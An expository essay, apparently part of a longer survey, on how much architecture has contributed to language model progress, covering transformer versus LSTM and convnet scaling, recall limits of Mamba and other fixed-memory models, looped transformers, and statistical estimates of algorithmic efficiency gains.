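In image recognition, an architecture that does worse with a small training set can do better with a large one. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats them like tokens. It did worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on about 1.3 million images, but better when pretrained on about 300 million. Convolutional networks are built on the assumption that nearby pixels belong together, which helps when data is scarce, while a transformer has to learn this from examples.

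*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) showed that convolutional networks trained on about four billion images, with compute budgets similar to those of the leading Vision Transformers, reached comparable accuracy. Many people had believed that transformers scale better on images, but much of their apparent advantage at scale had come from comparisons with convolutional networks trained with less data and compute.

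Nobody has published an equally large test of LSTMs on text. The evidence against them is stronger than the early evidence against convolutional networks, because LSTMs fall further behind as compute increases in controlled experiments on both text and speech. Still, the vision case is a good reason to be cautious about extrapolating from 20 million parameters.

### Most small gains are only small

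Before the transformer became the standard, researchers often reported new recurrent designs that beat the LSTM by a few points of perplexity. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, used automated tuning to compare the designs more fairly, and the ordinary LSTM beat the newer ones on standard tests, including Penn Treebank. The reported improvements had come largely from differences in tuning. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that better training techniques brought a recurrent model level with the transformer in translation.

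The same problem affected changes to the transformer. Narang and colleagues tested dozens of them against a baseline with 223 million parameters, and most of the changes that helped were of three kinds. Some were minor, such as a different activation function, the simple formula applied to numbers inside each layer. Others added parameters or made the model slower. The rest came from the same codebase used for the tests, which suggests that some reported gains depend on details of the software.

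Coding errors probably don't explain the disappointing results. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code for the new implementations, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct. A better objection is that the study used nearly the same training settings for every design, so a technique that needed different settings may have looked worse than it was.

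Some of the differences in their results are probably noise. Changing the activation function from ReLU to GELU left the final loss at 1.838 and slightly lowered the translation score, yet raised the SuperGLUE score from 71.7 to 75.8. Since the loss did not change, there is little reason to expect this four-point gain to grow with scale.

A few of the small improvements were real. Narang and colleagues found that SwiGLU and RMSNorm helped, and both are part of the modern transformer that Gundlach and colleagues tested. They brought gains of 17 and 9 per cent. Gains of that size are worth having on an expensive training run but would not by themselves give a model new abilities.

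AI systems can now run such searches themselves, much faster than people could at the same scale. *ИИ самостоятельно разработал 105 архитектур нейросетей*, a news report from October 2026, describes ASI-Arch, a system that proposed, coded and tested 1,773 designs for linear attention, which takes less computation than ordinary attention. About 150 designs went on from small-scale tests to a further stage, where 105 beat the baseline in models with 340 million parameters. The best improved the average score by 0.97 percentage points, compared with 0.34 for Mamba2, a strong design by human researchers.

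ASI-Arch's developers then trained the five most promising designs at 1.3 billion parameters, and the advantage held on six sets of tests not used in the earlier stages. This is good evidence that small runs can predict how designs will rank at a moderately larger size. It is weaker evidence about how often small runs miss a good design, because the process discards any design that does badly when small. An architecture that started behind and overtook the others later, as the transformer did on speech, could have been among those discarded.

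Forethought argues that growing compute makes such designs easier to discover. If the gain is 1,000-fold at today's budgets, even an implementation that wastes nine-tenths of it will clearly beat the old design. On this view, someone would have found the transformer before long even if Vaswani and colleagues had not. The argument works for designs that researchers are willing to test at large scale, but most ideas have to succeed in a small experiment first.

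None of the alternatives that Tay and colleagues tested improved faster with compute than the plain transformer, and when Gundlach and colleagues reverted the four newer refinements together, the scaling exponent changed by only 0.004. The move from the LSTM to the transformer is the clearest exception, and mixture-of-experts designs may be another. These results suggest that a new architecture's lead of a point or two will probably stay about that size or disappear as compute grows.

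A test at one budget cannot identify the exceptions. In the worked example, the new design has a 9 per cent lower avoidable loss at 100 times the starting budget, but a design with a constant 9 per cent advantage would have the same loss at that budget. If the old design's avoidable loss is 1 nat at that point, another tenfold increase in compute would separate the two new designs by only about 0.03 nats. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that loss varies by about 0.02 nats between runs that differ only in their random starting point. Researchers therefore need to test designs at several budgets across a wide range and tune them carefully at each one.

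## Models with similar average scores and different abilities

Two architectures can have almost the same loss with the same amount of compute and still differ sharply in one ability. The best-studied cases come from attempts to replace attention, which requires computation that grows with the square of a text's length. Researchers have proposed many layers that need less computation, and some bring perplexity close to a transformer's. Other researchers keep attention but run the same layers several times, which can make perplexity slightly worse but may improve reasoning.

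### Recall in models without attention

*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) compared transformers with gated convolutions. A gated convolution gives each token a weighted mix of earlier tokens, with weights that depend on how far back a token is and not on its content. A gate then multiplies the mix, entry by entry, by numbers that the network computes from the input. Each model was trained on 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. The transformer's perplexity was lower than the best gated convolution's by 2.14 at 70 million parameters, 0.59 at 160 million and 0.35 at 360 million.

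Those figures, which make the newer designs seem to be catching up, don't show where the remaining gap comes from. Arora and colleagues examined the predictions token by token and found that most of the gap came from associative recall. For example, if a text has mentioned Tim Rice and "Tim" appears again, a model can look back and predict "Rice".

A token in ordinary text counts as a recall token if it and the token before it have already appeared as a pair in the same text, and that pair occurred no more than 1,250 times in the training data. The frequency limit excludes pairs like "of the", which a model can memorise during training. About 6.4 per cent of tokens meet both conditions. The table gives perplexities for the models with about 360 million parameters.

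| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |

On recall tokens, the transformer typically gave the correct token a probability of about 0.51, and RWKV gave it about 0.26. On all other tokens, RWKV was slightly better. To calculate how much of a gap recall explains, Arora and colleagues multiplied the difference in loss on recall tokens by those tokens' share of the text, then divided by the overall difference in loss. Recall explained 82 per cent of the gap on average across the designs they tested, and nearly all of it for RWKV and Hyena at this size.

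Extra compute closes Hyena's gap with the transformer much faster in average loss than in recall. On the scaling curve of Kaplan and colleagues, Hyena would need roughly 1.8 times the compute to match the transformer's average loss. But a Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained with about 100 times as much compute as a transformer with 70 million, still had a higher perplexity on recall tokens (3.43 against 2.41).

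The rule for finding recall tokens is crude because it misses cases where the earlier mention used different words and includes some tokens that a model could guess without looking back. Arora and colleagues therefore also tested the explanation by changing a model. They added attention to three layers of a simple gated convolution with a perplexity of 11.01, but only for tokens that had already occurred in the text. Perplexity fell to 9.54, almost the transformer's 9.44. When they applied the same attention to randomly chosen tokens, perplexity rose to 12.94. This is much stronger evidence than the 82 per cent figure that recall causes the gap.

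### A synthetic test of recall

Gated convolutions had already passed their designers' recall tests. In those tests, a model read a list of pairs and answered one query at the end, usually with a vocabulary of fewer than 50 symbols. Ordinary text is harder because a single passage can require several recalls, at unpredictable places, from a vocabulary of many thousands.

Arora and colleagues designed a test with these features. A model might read "A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2" and then have to give the number that followed A, C, F, E and B in turn. The test used 8,192 different symbols and sequences of 64 to 512 tokens. Two-layer networks with attention solved the task at every length with a width of 64. The gated convolutions did not exceed 90 per cent accuracy unless their width was at least the number of tokens in the sequence.

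The matching item may be 10 tokens back in one text and 300 in another. Attention finds it by comparing content, so distance doesn't matter. A gated convolution uses the same distance weights for every text, so it needs extra width to cover every distance at which a match could occur.

### Why a fixed-size memory limits copying

Mamba is a state-space model, a modern recurrent network that reads text in order and has a fixed-size memory. Unlike a gated convolution, it adjusts how much it stores and discards based on each token's content. It also needs the same amount of computation for each new token, however long the text is. But *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proved that no model with a fixed-size memory can copy arbitrarily long texts.

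The proof is a counting argument. After reading a string, the model must reproduce it from memory alone, so it can produce at most as many different copies as its memory has states. A memory of 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, but there are about 2¹⁴¹⁰ possible strings of 300 letters, so the model must fail on nearly all of them, whatever its parameters. In general, with |S| memory states, D symbols and strings of length L, the error rate on random strings is more than 1 − |S|/D^L.

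A transformer avoids this limit because it keeps the keys and values of every token, so its memory grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues describe a two-layer transformer that copies a string by finding where the last few tokens it wrote appear in the original, then writing the token that follows them there. Its width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the string's length. Trained transformers seem to learn a similar method. They became less accurate when the researchers put repeated runs of five or more tokens in a string, which would make the lookup ambiguous.

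Jelassi and colleagues then compared two existing families of language models, Mamba and the Pythia transformers. Both were trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer, and Mamba generally had slightly lower perplexity than a Pythia model of the same size. The researchers gave each model an invented phone book and asked for one person's number. When the phone book had 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer, with 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion. The two designs answered questions about short paragraphs about equally well, but Mamba's accuracy fell faster as the paragraphs got longer.

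The counting argument doesn't fully explain these failures. By the paper's estimate, a memory of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold about 2,000 tokens, and the larger Mamba models had enough memory for texts that they failed to copy. The order of the input also matters. When small models learned a lookup task in which the query came before the text, the fixed-memory designs did as well as the best transformer. They could store the query and ignore everything in the text except the match.

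### Mamba and the transformer at 8 billion parameters

Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) made the comparison at a more practical scale in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*. They trained a transformer, Mamba and its faster successor Mamba-2, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens with the same training settings. They also trained a transformer, a Mamba-2 model and a hybrid of the two on 3.5 trillion tokens.

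After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 averaged 68.6 per cent on five standard tests of common sense and school science, and the transformer averaged 67.9. On MMLU, with five solved examples in the prompt, the transformer scored 46.3 per cent and Mamba-2 scored 29.2, which is not much better than guessing.

That gap came mostly from the form of the questions. In the usual version of MMLU, the prompt lists four answers labelled A to D and the model has to produce a letter, which means connecting the content of an answer to its label. Waleffe and colleagues also scored the models on the probability they gave to the text of each answer, without listing the options in the prompt. This way, the transformer scored 39.2 per cent, Mamba 39.3 and Mamba-2 38.2. The Mamba models had apparently learned as much as the transformer, but not how to handle the format. More training largely closed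 the gap on the usual version, to 1.4 points after 3.5 trillion tokens.

On the phone-book task, the transformer almost always gave the right number for phone books of up to 4,096 tokens, the context length used in its training. Mamba and Mamba-2 began to fail at about 500 tokens, and Mamba-2 still did so after training on 3.5 trillion tokens. Their wrong answers often had several correct digits in the right places, so they had kept an approximate version of each entry. Telling them at the start whose number they would need helped, but they still made more errors as the phone book grew.

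The hybrid had attention in 4 of its 56 layers. It beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average. Waleffe and colleagues predicted that it would generate text up to eight times as fast as the transformer after a long input. A version with further training on long texts looked up numbers perfectly in phone books of more than 150,000 tokens. The hybrids still had trouble with three tests that required combining information from several documents.

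On the 12-test average, the transformer scored 53.2, Mamba-2 54.7 and the hybrid 55.8. Mamba-2 scored higher than the transformer but, unlike the transformer, cannot reliably find a phone number in a list about a page long. The hybrid's few attention layers make such lookups possible, though its average is only 1.1 points above Mamba-2's.

### How much of the deficit comes from training

If Mamba often has enough capacity to store the information it loses, better training might help. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) investigated this by changing one component at a time in very small recurrent models of about 29,000 parameters.

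Much of the difference between recurrent designs came from a component unrelated to long-term memory. Mamba includes a short convolution that mixes each token with the three before it. Adding this convolution to another recurrent design, without changing the training settings, raised recall from 52 to 98 per cent on a test with 32 pairs. But part of that gain came from how well the settings suited each version. When Boesch and Wee tuned the learning rate for both, recall was 87 per cent without the convolution and almost 100 per cent with it.

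They then gave two-layer models only 4 pairs, followed by irrelevant tokens and a query. The recurrent designs fell to chance, about 2 per cent, even with sequences of 64 tokens, while a model with attention was always right. Memory size could not be the cause, since the same kind of model had just stored 32 pairs. Boesch and Wee suggest that the models never learned to protect the pairs from being overwritten, because one answer at the end of each sequence gives very little information about what to store.

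To test this, they kept the architecture and varied the distance between the pairs and the query during training, so that training included easy cases too. Recall on the hardest cases rose from 2 to 100 per cent in the best run, but the method was unreliable. Of ten runs that differed only in their random starting point, seven learned the task. With sequences of 512 tokens, gradually increasing the distance on a fixed schedule failed in all six runs, but increasing it only when the model was succeeding worked in all six.

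These results show that failing a recall test does not prove that a design cannot recall. But the tasks were tiny compared with a 4,000-token phone book. Boesch and Wee also report follow-up work on language models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, in which similar training produced high recall in most runs. Those models did no better than chance on symbols outside the range they were trained on, so they had not acquired the general lookup ability of a transformer. The counting argument also still holds, whatever the training method, once a text exceeds the memory.

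Changing the input can also help. Boesch and Wee describe a 2024 technique called Just Read Twice, which repeats the prompt so that a recurrent model reads the text again after it has seen the question. The model can then store what it needs to answer the question and discard the rest. In their account, this closes most of the recall gap in recurrent language models. The model has to read twice as much, but for a long text this can still take less computation than comparing every pair of tokens.

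### How a looped transformer works

Architectures can also differ in how many steps of computation they apply to each token. An ordinary transformer passes a token through each layer once, while a looped transformer repeats some of the layers, which adds depth without adding parameters.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, divide the network into three parts, and most of the later studies use the same arrangement:

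1. The first few layers, called the prelude, turn the tokens into lists of numbers.
2. The core, a block of middle layers, takes the prelude's output and a current state, which starts out random, and produces a new state.
3. The core runs again on its own new state, with the same parameters. It receives the prelude's output each time, so the original text remains available.
4. After the chosen number of loops, the last few layers, called the coda, turn the final state into probabilities for the next token.

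Suppose the prelude and coda have two layers each and the core has four. With four loops, every token passes through 2 + 4 × 4 + 2 = 20 layers, but the model stores only eight. It needs about as much computation as an ordinary 20-layer model of the same width, because running a layer again takes as much work as running a new one.

Geiping and colleagues chose the number of loops at random during training so that users could choose how much computation to spend on an answer. Their model has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 800 billion tokens. On a set of school science questions, the same trained model scored 49.1 per cent with the fewest loops they report and 69.9 per cent with the most. The last increase in loops added only 0.4 points.

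These scores show that the loops help that model, but not that a looped design is better than an ordinary one. An ordinary transformer with 7 billion parameters, trained on more than three times as much text, scored 74.3 per cent on the same questions. The training data also differed, since Geiping and colleagues chose a mix with an unusually large share of code and mathematics.

### The limit on serial computation

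Depth matters because some computations must be done in order. Each layer of a transformer works only on the outputs of earlier layers, so a 24-layer model can carry out about 24 dependent rounds of computation before it produces the next token, however difficult that token is. Making the layers wider lets the model do more in each round but does not add rounds.

The number of rounds a problem needs depends on how well it can be split up. A network could add 32 numbers in five rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the 16 results in pairs, and so on. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can solve a general version of this problem if the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the number of items. Doubling the list would take only one more round. Other problems have no known shortcut like this, and a model with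 fixed depth will fail on them at shorter lengths. The proof shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training might not find them.

Writing out intermediate steps helps because each token the model writes starts another pass through all the layers. Saunshi and colleagues prove that a looped model can in principle imitate a given number of written steps with the same number of loops. The computation for each token is still limited, but the limit depends on the number of loops rather than the number of stored layers.

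LSTMs have different abilities because their memory goes through another step of computation with every token they read. Jelassi and colleagues cite experiments in which LSTMs easily learned to track a small changing value through a long text, while transformers failed on texts unlike those in training. Transformers lack this token-to-token chain, which lets them train faster.

### Worse perplexity and better reasoning

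Saunshi and colleagues trained ordinary and looped transformers on 250 billion tokens of the Pile. The largest model had 24 layers and about a billion parameters. The looped models had fewer layers but repeated them enough times to match the largest model's depth and computation. The table gives perplexity, then average accuracy in per cent on three groups of tests.

| Model | Perplexity | Facts from memory | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
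|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 12 layers, run once | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 4 layers, run once | 10.12 | 1.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |

The reasoning primitives are mostly puzzles such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?", in which the model follows a chain of assignments. The four-layer looped model had the best score in the table on these, even though its perplexity was much worse than the 24-layer model's. It was also much worse at recalling facts. This fits the idea that a model stores facts in its parameters, while following a chain depends more on depth.

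Saunshi and colleagues made an even closer comparison using an ordinary 24-layer model. During training, they added a penalty that pushed each block of four layers to resemble the next, so the network behaved almost like a looped one. Perplexity hardly changed, from 7.40 to 7.38, but the score on maths problems rose from 29.3 to 36.4 and the score on reasoning primitives from 47.5 to 57.2. These results came from the best of five settings. A weaker penalty lowered the score on reasoning primitives to 42.5, and larger blocks gave smaller gains on maths. Some of the 9.7-point gain on reasoning primitives may therefore come from picking the best result.

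In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) repeated the comparison with 116 training runs at six compute budgets, choosing the best model size for each design and budget. All the models were 20 layers deep and made one, two, four or eight passes through the core. The looped models had a higher loss than the one-pass models at every budget, by 0.03 to 0.06 nats with two passes and 0.09 to 0.12 with eight.

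They described the cost of reusing parameters by adding one exponent to a standard scaling law:

L = E + A(N_once + r^φ·N_rec)^(−α) + B·D^(−β).

Here N_once is the number of parameters that each token passes through once, N_rec is the number in the core, r is the number of loops, and D is the number of training tokens. The exponent φ would be 1 if running a block again were as good as adding a new one, and 0 if repetition achieved nothing. The fitted value was 0.46, so four loops make the core equivalent to one about 1.9 times its size (4^0.46). A four-loop model with 410 million parameters then performs like an ordinary one with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion.

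Schwethelm and colleagues also found that looped models were weaker on factual questions, but they did not find the lead in reasoning that Saunshi and colleagues reported. They trained each design three times at their largest regular budget, and the designs differed on maths problems and reasoning primitives no more than runs of the same design did. In one pair of larger runs, the looped model trailed by 0.061 nats in ordinary loss and by 0.081 on factual questions, but was level on reasoning primitives.

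So looping seems to hurt reasoning less than recall of facts, but it is uncertain whether it improves reasoning at equal compute. The two studies are not directly comparable. Saunshi and colleagues measured accuracy and trained with several times as much compute as even the larger pair of runs. Schwethelm and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers, and their models may have been too small to show a difference in reasoning.

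Another of their experiments shows that loss can fall even when looping becomes less effective. To save compute, developers often train looped models by tracing errors back through only the last few loops. When Schwethelm and colleagues did this and used the saved compute to train on more text, loss fell, but so did φ, from 0.45 to 0.38. The extra data made the models better on average, although each loop contributed less.

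### How looping scales

According to Schwethelm and colleagues, ByteDance's Ouro family of looped models and the looped model built by Geiping and colleagues often match much larger ordinary transformers on standard tests. Both projects used up to about 3 billion parameters. Having fewer parameters saves storage, but every loop adds computation during training and use, so these results do not show that looping makes better use of compute.

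Studies that seem to disagree about looping often hold different quantities equal. *Parcae* (2026) reports predictable scaling laws for looped models, though only at small sizes. Its looped models had a lower loss than ordinary transformers with the same number of parameters and the same data, but they also did more computation. Schwethelm and colleagues held compute equal and found that looped models had a higher loss. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) uses one formula to combine model size, data, the number of loops and the share of sub-networks in use. In that formula, the benefit of adding loops has a limit.

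Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) found in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* that looping can improve scaling if the number of loops increases during training. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so the idea is to add depth later in training, when it is more useful. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, a standard transformer needed 1.36 times as much compute to match this design, and the advantage grew with scale. Giving each added pass its own parameters raised this factor to 1.55, so the advantage did not come from sharing parameters between loops. A fixed number of loops did not improve the scaling exponent.

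They tested the forecast by training a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the largest compute budget used to fit the curve, and its loss matched the prediction. At that budget, the new design had a 1.8-fold compute advantage over a standard transformer, and they project a 2.7-fold advantage at 10²⁵ FLOPs. The same model matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a set of language tests with about 20 times less compute. If the new design accounts for a factor of 1.8, the remaining factor of about 11 presumably comes from better data and training methods since 2020.

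This is one of the few reports of a change to the transformer that improves the scaling exponent, but the gain at 10²⁰ FLOPs is smaller than the one Gundlach and colleagues measured between LSTMs and transformers with a thousandth of that compute. Looping may be more useful when text is scarce. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues trained models for ten passes over the same 100 million tokens, and looped models matched the standard transformer's best result while using 2.2 times less compute. This was because looping added depth without adding parameters that the model could use to memorise the text.

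### How researchers found the differences

Specialised tests revealed most of these differences, and researchers designed many of the tests because theory suggested a weakness. For example, Mamba's fixed-size memory is a reason to test whether it can look up numbers in a phone book. The perplexity figures, which slightly favoured Mamba over Pythia, would not have suggested this test.

Du and colleagues found that transformers with the same loss do about equally well on a range of tests. The recall experiments show that this rule can fail badly across architectures, and the transformer does not always do better. In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024), Mamba was more accurate than a transformer on one synthetic test of learning from examples, although the transformer had lower perplexity. Mamba did worse on another such test.

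The evidence is much stronger for recall than for reasoning. Several groups found the recall deficit in models ranging from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, a proof explains part of it, and adding a little attention removes most of the deficit. The evidence that looped models reason better comes mainly from one study, and in a later study the advantage could have been due to chance. Any two models will differ on some specialised test if enough are run, so a single surprising result needs to be repeated before it is treated as strong evidence.

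A specialised test can also be too easy, as the one-query recall tests were, or too artificial to matter. Few people need a language model to search a phone book, since ordinary software does that perfectly. But answering questions about a long document, continuing a program that uses names defined hundreds of lines earlier, and learning from examples in a prompt all depend on retrieving exact details. A model that fails at recall is much less useful for these tasks than its average score suggests, though someone who wants short, general answers may never notice the difference.

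Recall probably contributed less to the transformer's lead over competing translation models in 2017, since the best of them already had attention. It may explain more of why plain LSTMs do worse than transformers on the later tokens of a long input, but Kaplan and colleagues did not measure the recall tokens separately, so their results don't show how much.

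## Statistical accounts of where the progress came from

Controlled experiments compare a few designs at a time, usually at small sizes. Researchers have used statistical analyses of published models to estimate how much architecture has contributed to the progress of language models as a whole. Their estimates of the transformer's share of the efficiency gain range from less than a quarter to almost three-quarters.

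### A regression on 231 published models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) gathered results for more than 400 language models. For 231 of them, they had all the data the analysis needed: perplexity on Penn Treebank or on one of two collections of Wikipedia articles, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text.

They started from a scaling law in which loss falls as model size N and training data D grow. They then assumed that better methods have the same effect as a larger model and more data, and that this effect grows by a constant percentage each year. The regression therefore uses an effective model size and an effective amount of data:

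N_eff = N·e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(b(Y − Y₀)).

Here Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the fitted rates of progress. Because compute is proportional to model size times data, effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. If effective model size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

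Ho and colleagues similarly found that the compute needed to reach a given perplexity halved about every eight months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 22 months.

The study is best known for a much larger number, a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2014 and 2023, which Gundlach and colleagues apply to the period from 2012. This number is an extrapolation from a halving time of 7.5 months, which gives 14.4 halvings in nine years, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000. The result is very sensitive to the halving time. Eight months would give about 12,000, and 22 months only 30. The median from the version of the regression that the study's researchers preferred, 6.1 months, would give about 210,000. They call the extrapolation naive and point out that their data contain no gain of even 10,000-fold.

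Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same nine years, which is slightly under two-thirds of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. For particular pairs of models, Ho and colleagues also estimated how much each factor contributed to the improvement from one model to the other, averaging its contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. They attribute 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement to larger models and datasets and 5 to 40 per cent to better methods. Between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3, better methods account for only 7 per cent.

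To isolate the transformer's effect, the statistical model includes a constant that lowers the predicted loss for transformers only. The fitted loss for transformers was 5.4 per cent lower than for other designs of the same size, date and amount of data. Another design would need about 9.6 times the compute to match that loss, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4.3 to 34.5. On a logarithmic scale, 9.6 is 23 per cent of the 22,000-fold total, or nearly two years of progress.

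The regression cannot show whether the transformer's advantage grows with compute, because the preferred version gives all architectures the same scaling exponents. Versions in which the exponents changed over time predicted held-out results about equally well. The researchers also tested several years for a change in the rate of progress. They found a pronounced speed-up at 2017 but only marginal ones at the others, and they do not regard this pattern as strong evidence of a break.

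### Rebuilding the gain from its parts

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by combining the effects of known innovations. Their own small-scale experiments explained less than tenfold, and adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to only about 76-fold.

They then extrapolated the curves from their LSTM and transformer runs to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023. This raised the total to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year since 2012.

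| Change | Efficiency gain at the 2023 budget | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the transformer | 352 | 72% |
| The Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The last row includes the twofold gain the researchers assumed for mixture-of-experts designs. Even so, 22,000 is 6.5 times the total. They suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

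The figure of 352 is extrapolated from training runs about 65,000 times smaller than the budget it describes. According to Epoch AI, an earlier version of the research gave a total of more than 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOPs, and the larger budget probably explains only part of the difference. The ranking of the causes is more stable than the total. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents, the two changes at the top of the table still explained most of the gain.

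Rough agreement with 22,000 does not confirm the reconstruction either, because the confidence interval around that number is wide enough to include a total of 100.

### The Chinchilla correction

Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that model size should grow with the 0.73 power of compute and data with the 0.27 power. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times bigger and train it on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2 each for the same increase in compute. The correction is named after Chinchilla, the model they trained to test it.

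Later researchers traced the mistake mainly to the small size of the models that Kaplan and colleagues used. Kaplan's team had also not counted the parameters that turn tokens into lists of numbers, which make up a large share of a small model, and had started every run with a warm-up period of the same length.

OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 20. The same compute could have trained a model with 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. By their scaling law, this would have cut the avoidable loss from 0.31 to 0.27 nats, reducing the total loss by only about 2 per cent. But to get the same improvement without changing the ratio of tokens to parameters, OpenAI would have needed about 2.5 times the compute. This is in line with the estimate by Ho and colleagues that correcting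 the ratio reduces the compute needed by a factor of two to four at the scale of leading models.

Like the step from the LSTM to the transformer, the correction matters more at larger scale. The two rules give similar results at the budgets that Kaplan and colleagues tested, but at very large budgets the saving grows roughly with the square root of compute. The estimate of 3.7 assumes that developers followed the first rule and then the second, but Gundlach and colleagues say that for many models nobody knows which rule developers followed.

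### Why the rate of progress depends on the reference model

Suppose a developer adopts a mixture-of-experts transformer and from then on increases only its compute budget, at the historical rate. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the developer's efficiency appears to improve by about 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Compared with a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, the gain stays at a factor of two, so the rate of progress is zero.

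Both figures are correct. If the gain over the LSTM grew by 63 per cent a year, it would multiply 19-fold in six years without any new ideas. This growth would save a company that already uses transformers nothing on its next model, though the company would fall behind if it went back to LSTMs.

This may explain much of the disagreement over the transformer's share, which is 23 per cent in one study and 72 per cent in the other. The regression by Ho and colleagues credits the transformer with a constant advantage and attributes later improvement to the passage of time. If the advantage actually grew as budgets rose, that growth could appear in the regression as a series of new innovations. A dataset with many recent models trained on small budgets would guard against this, since those models would show little progress. But compute and publication date rose together in the data, and Ho and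 colleagues acknowledge that this makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

The reconstruction also implies that developers with small budgets have benefited much less from new methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOPs over the whole period. Ten years of chip improvement at the rate of Moore's law would yield a gain of about 32-fold.

### Better data or better models

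Neither study could measure the effect of better data. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text, and Ho and colleagues used a regression that cannot separate the effect of better data from the effect of better use of data.

Patel and Han tested this directly in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe and one public dataset, then trained models using combinations of recipe and dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets ran from a copy of GPT-2's training data, with about 9 billion tokens, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered with a trained classifier. Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

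At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, training on the 2025 data took 12.0 times less compute than training on the 2019 data to reach the same score, and the 2025 model recipe was 3.7 times as efficient as the 2019 one. Data therefore improved efficiency by 51 per cent a year, and model recipes by 24 per cent.

The two gains multiply to 44-fold, but the yearly rate of 57 per cent that Patel and Han report for both improvements together comes to only about 15-fold over six years. The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the 2019 data, probably because most of the test questions are about ordinary English prose.

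Patel and Han think work on models did matter, mainly by making more compute usable. As models and clusters of chips grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and much research on models has gone into preventing this. Experiments with small models show little benefit from such work, because small models seldom have these problems. These experiments may also exaggerate the value of clean data, since small models have little capacity to spare for poor text.

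All of these recipes are transformers, so the experiment measures the gain from refining the transformer, while the figure of 352 estimates the gain from adopting it. Patel and Han found that refinements gave a factor of 3.7, which is roughly in line with the factor of 2.6 that Gundlach and colleagues found for a different set of changes. Data could have mattered more than architecture since 2019 even if the switch to the transformer mattered more than either.

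### Byrnes's account and the dispute with Amodei

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, tells a similar story. He researches AI safety and says that he has never trained a language model. Drawing heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, he argues that the transformer made a huge difference and that later improvements to the core learning method have added perhaps another tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He counts four other kinds of progress separately:

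- Some techniques make long inputs affordable. He thinks these are very important but can't put a number on them.
- Engineers adapt software to particular chips, which can bring large savings but has a ceiling, because nobody can use more than 100 per cent of a chip.
- Companies improve their data, partly by paying experts to write it and partly by training small models on the output of larger ones.
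- Other changes, such as reinforcement learning and the use of tools, add abilities and do not fit on a scale of efficiency.

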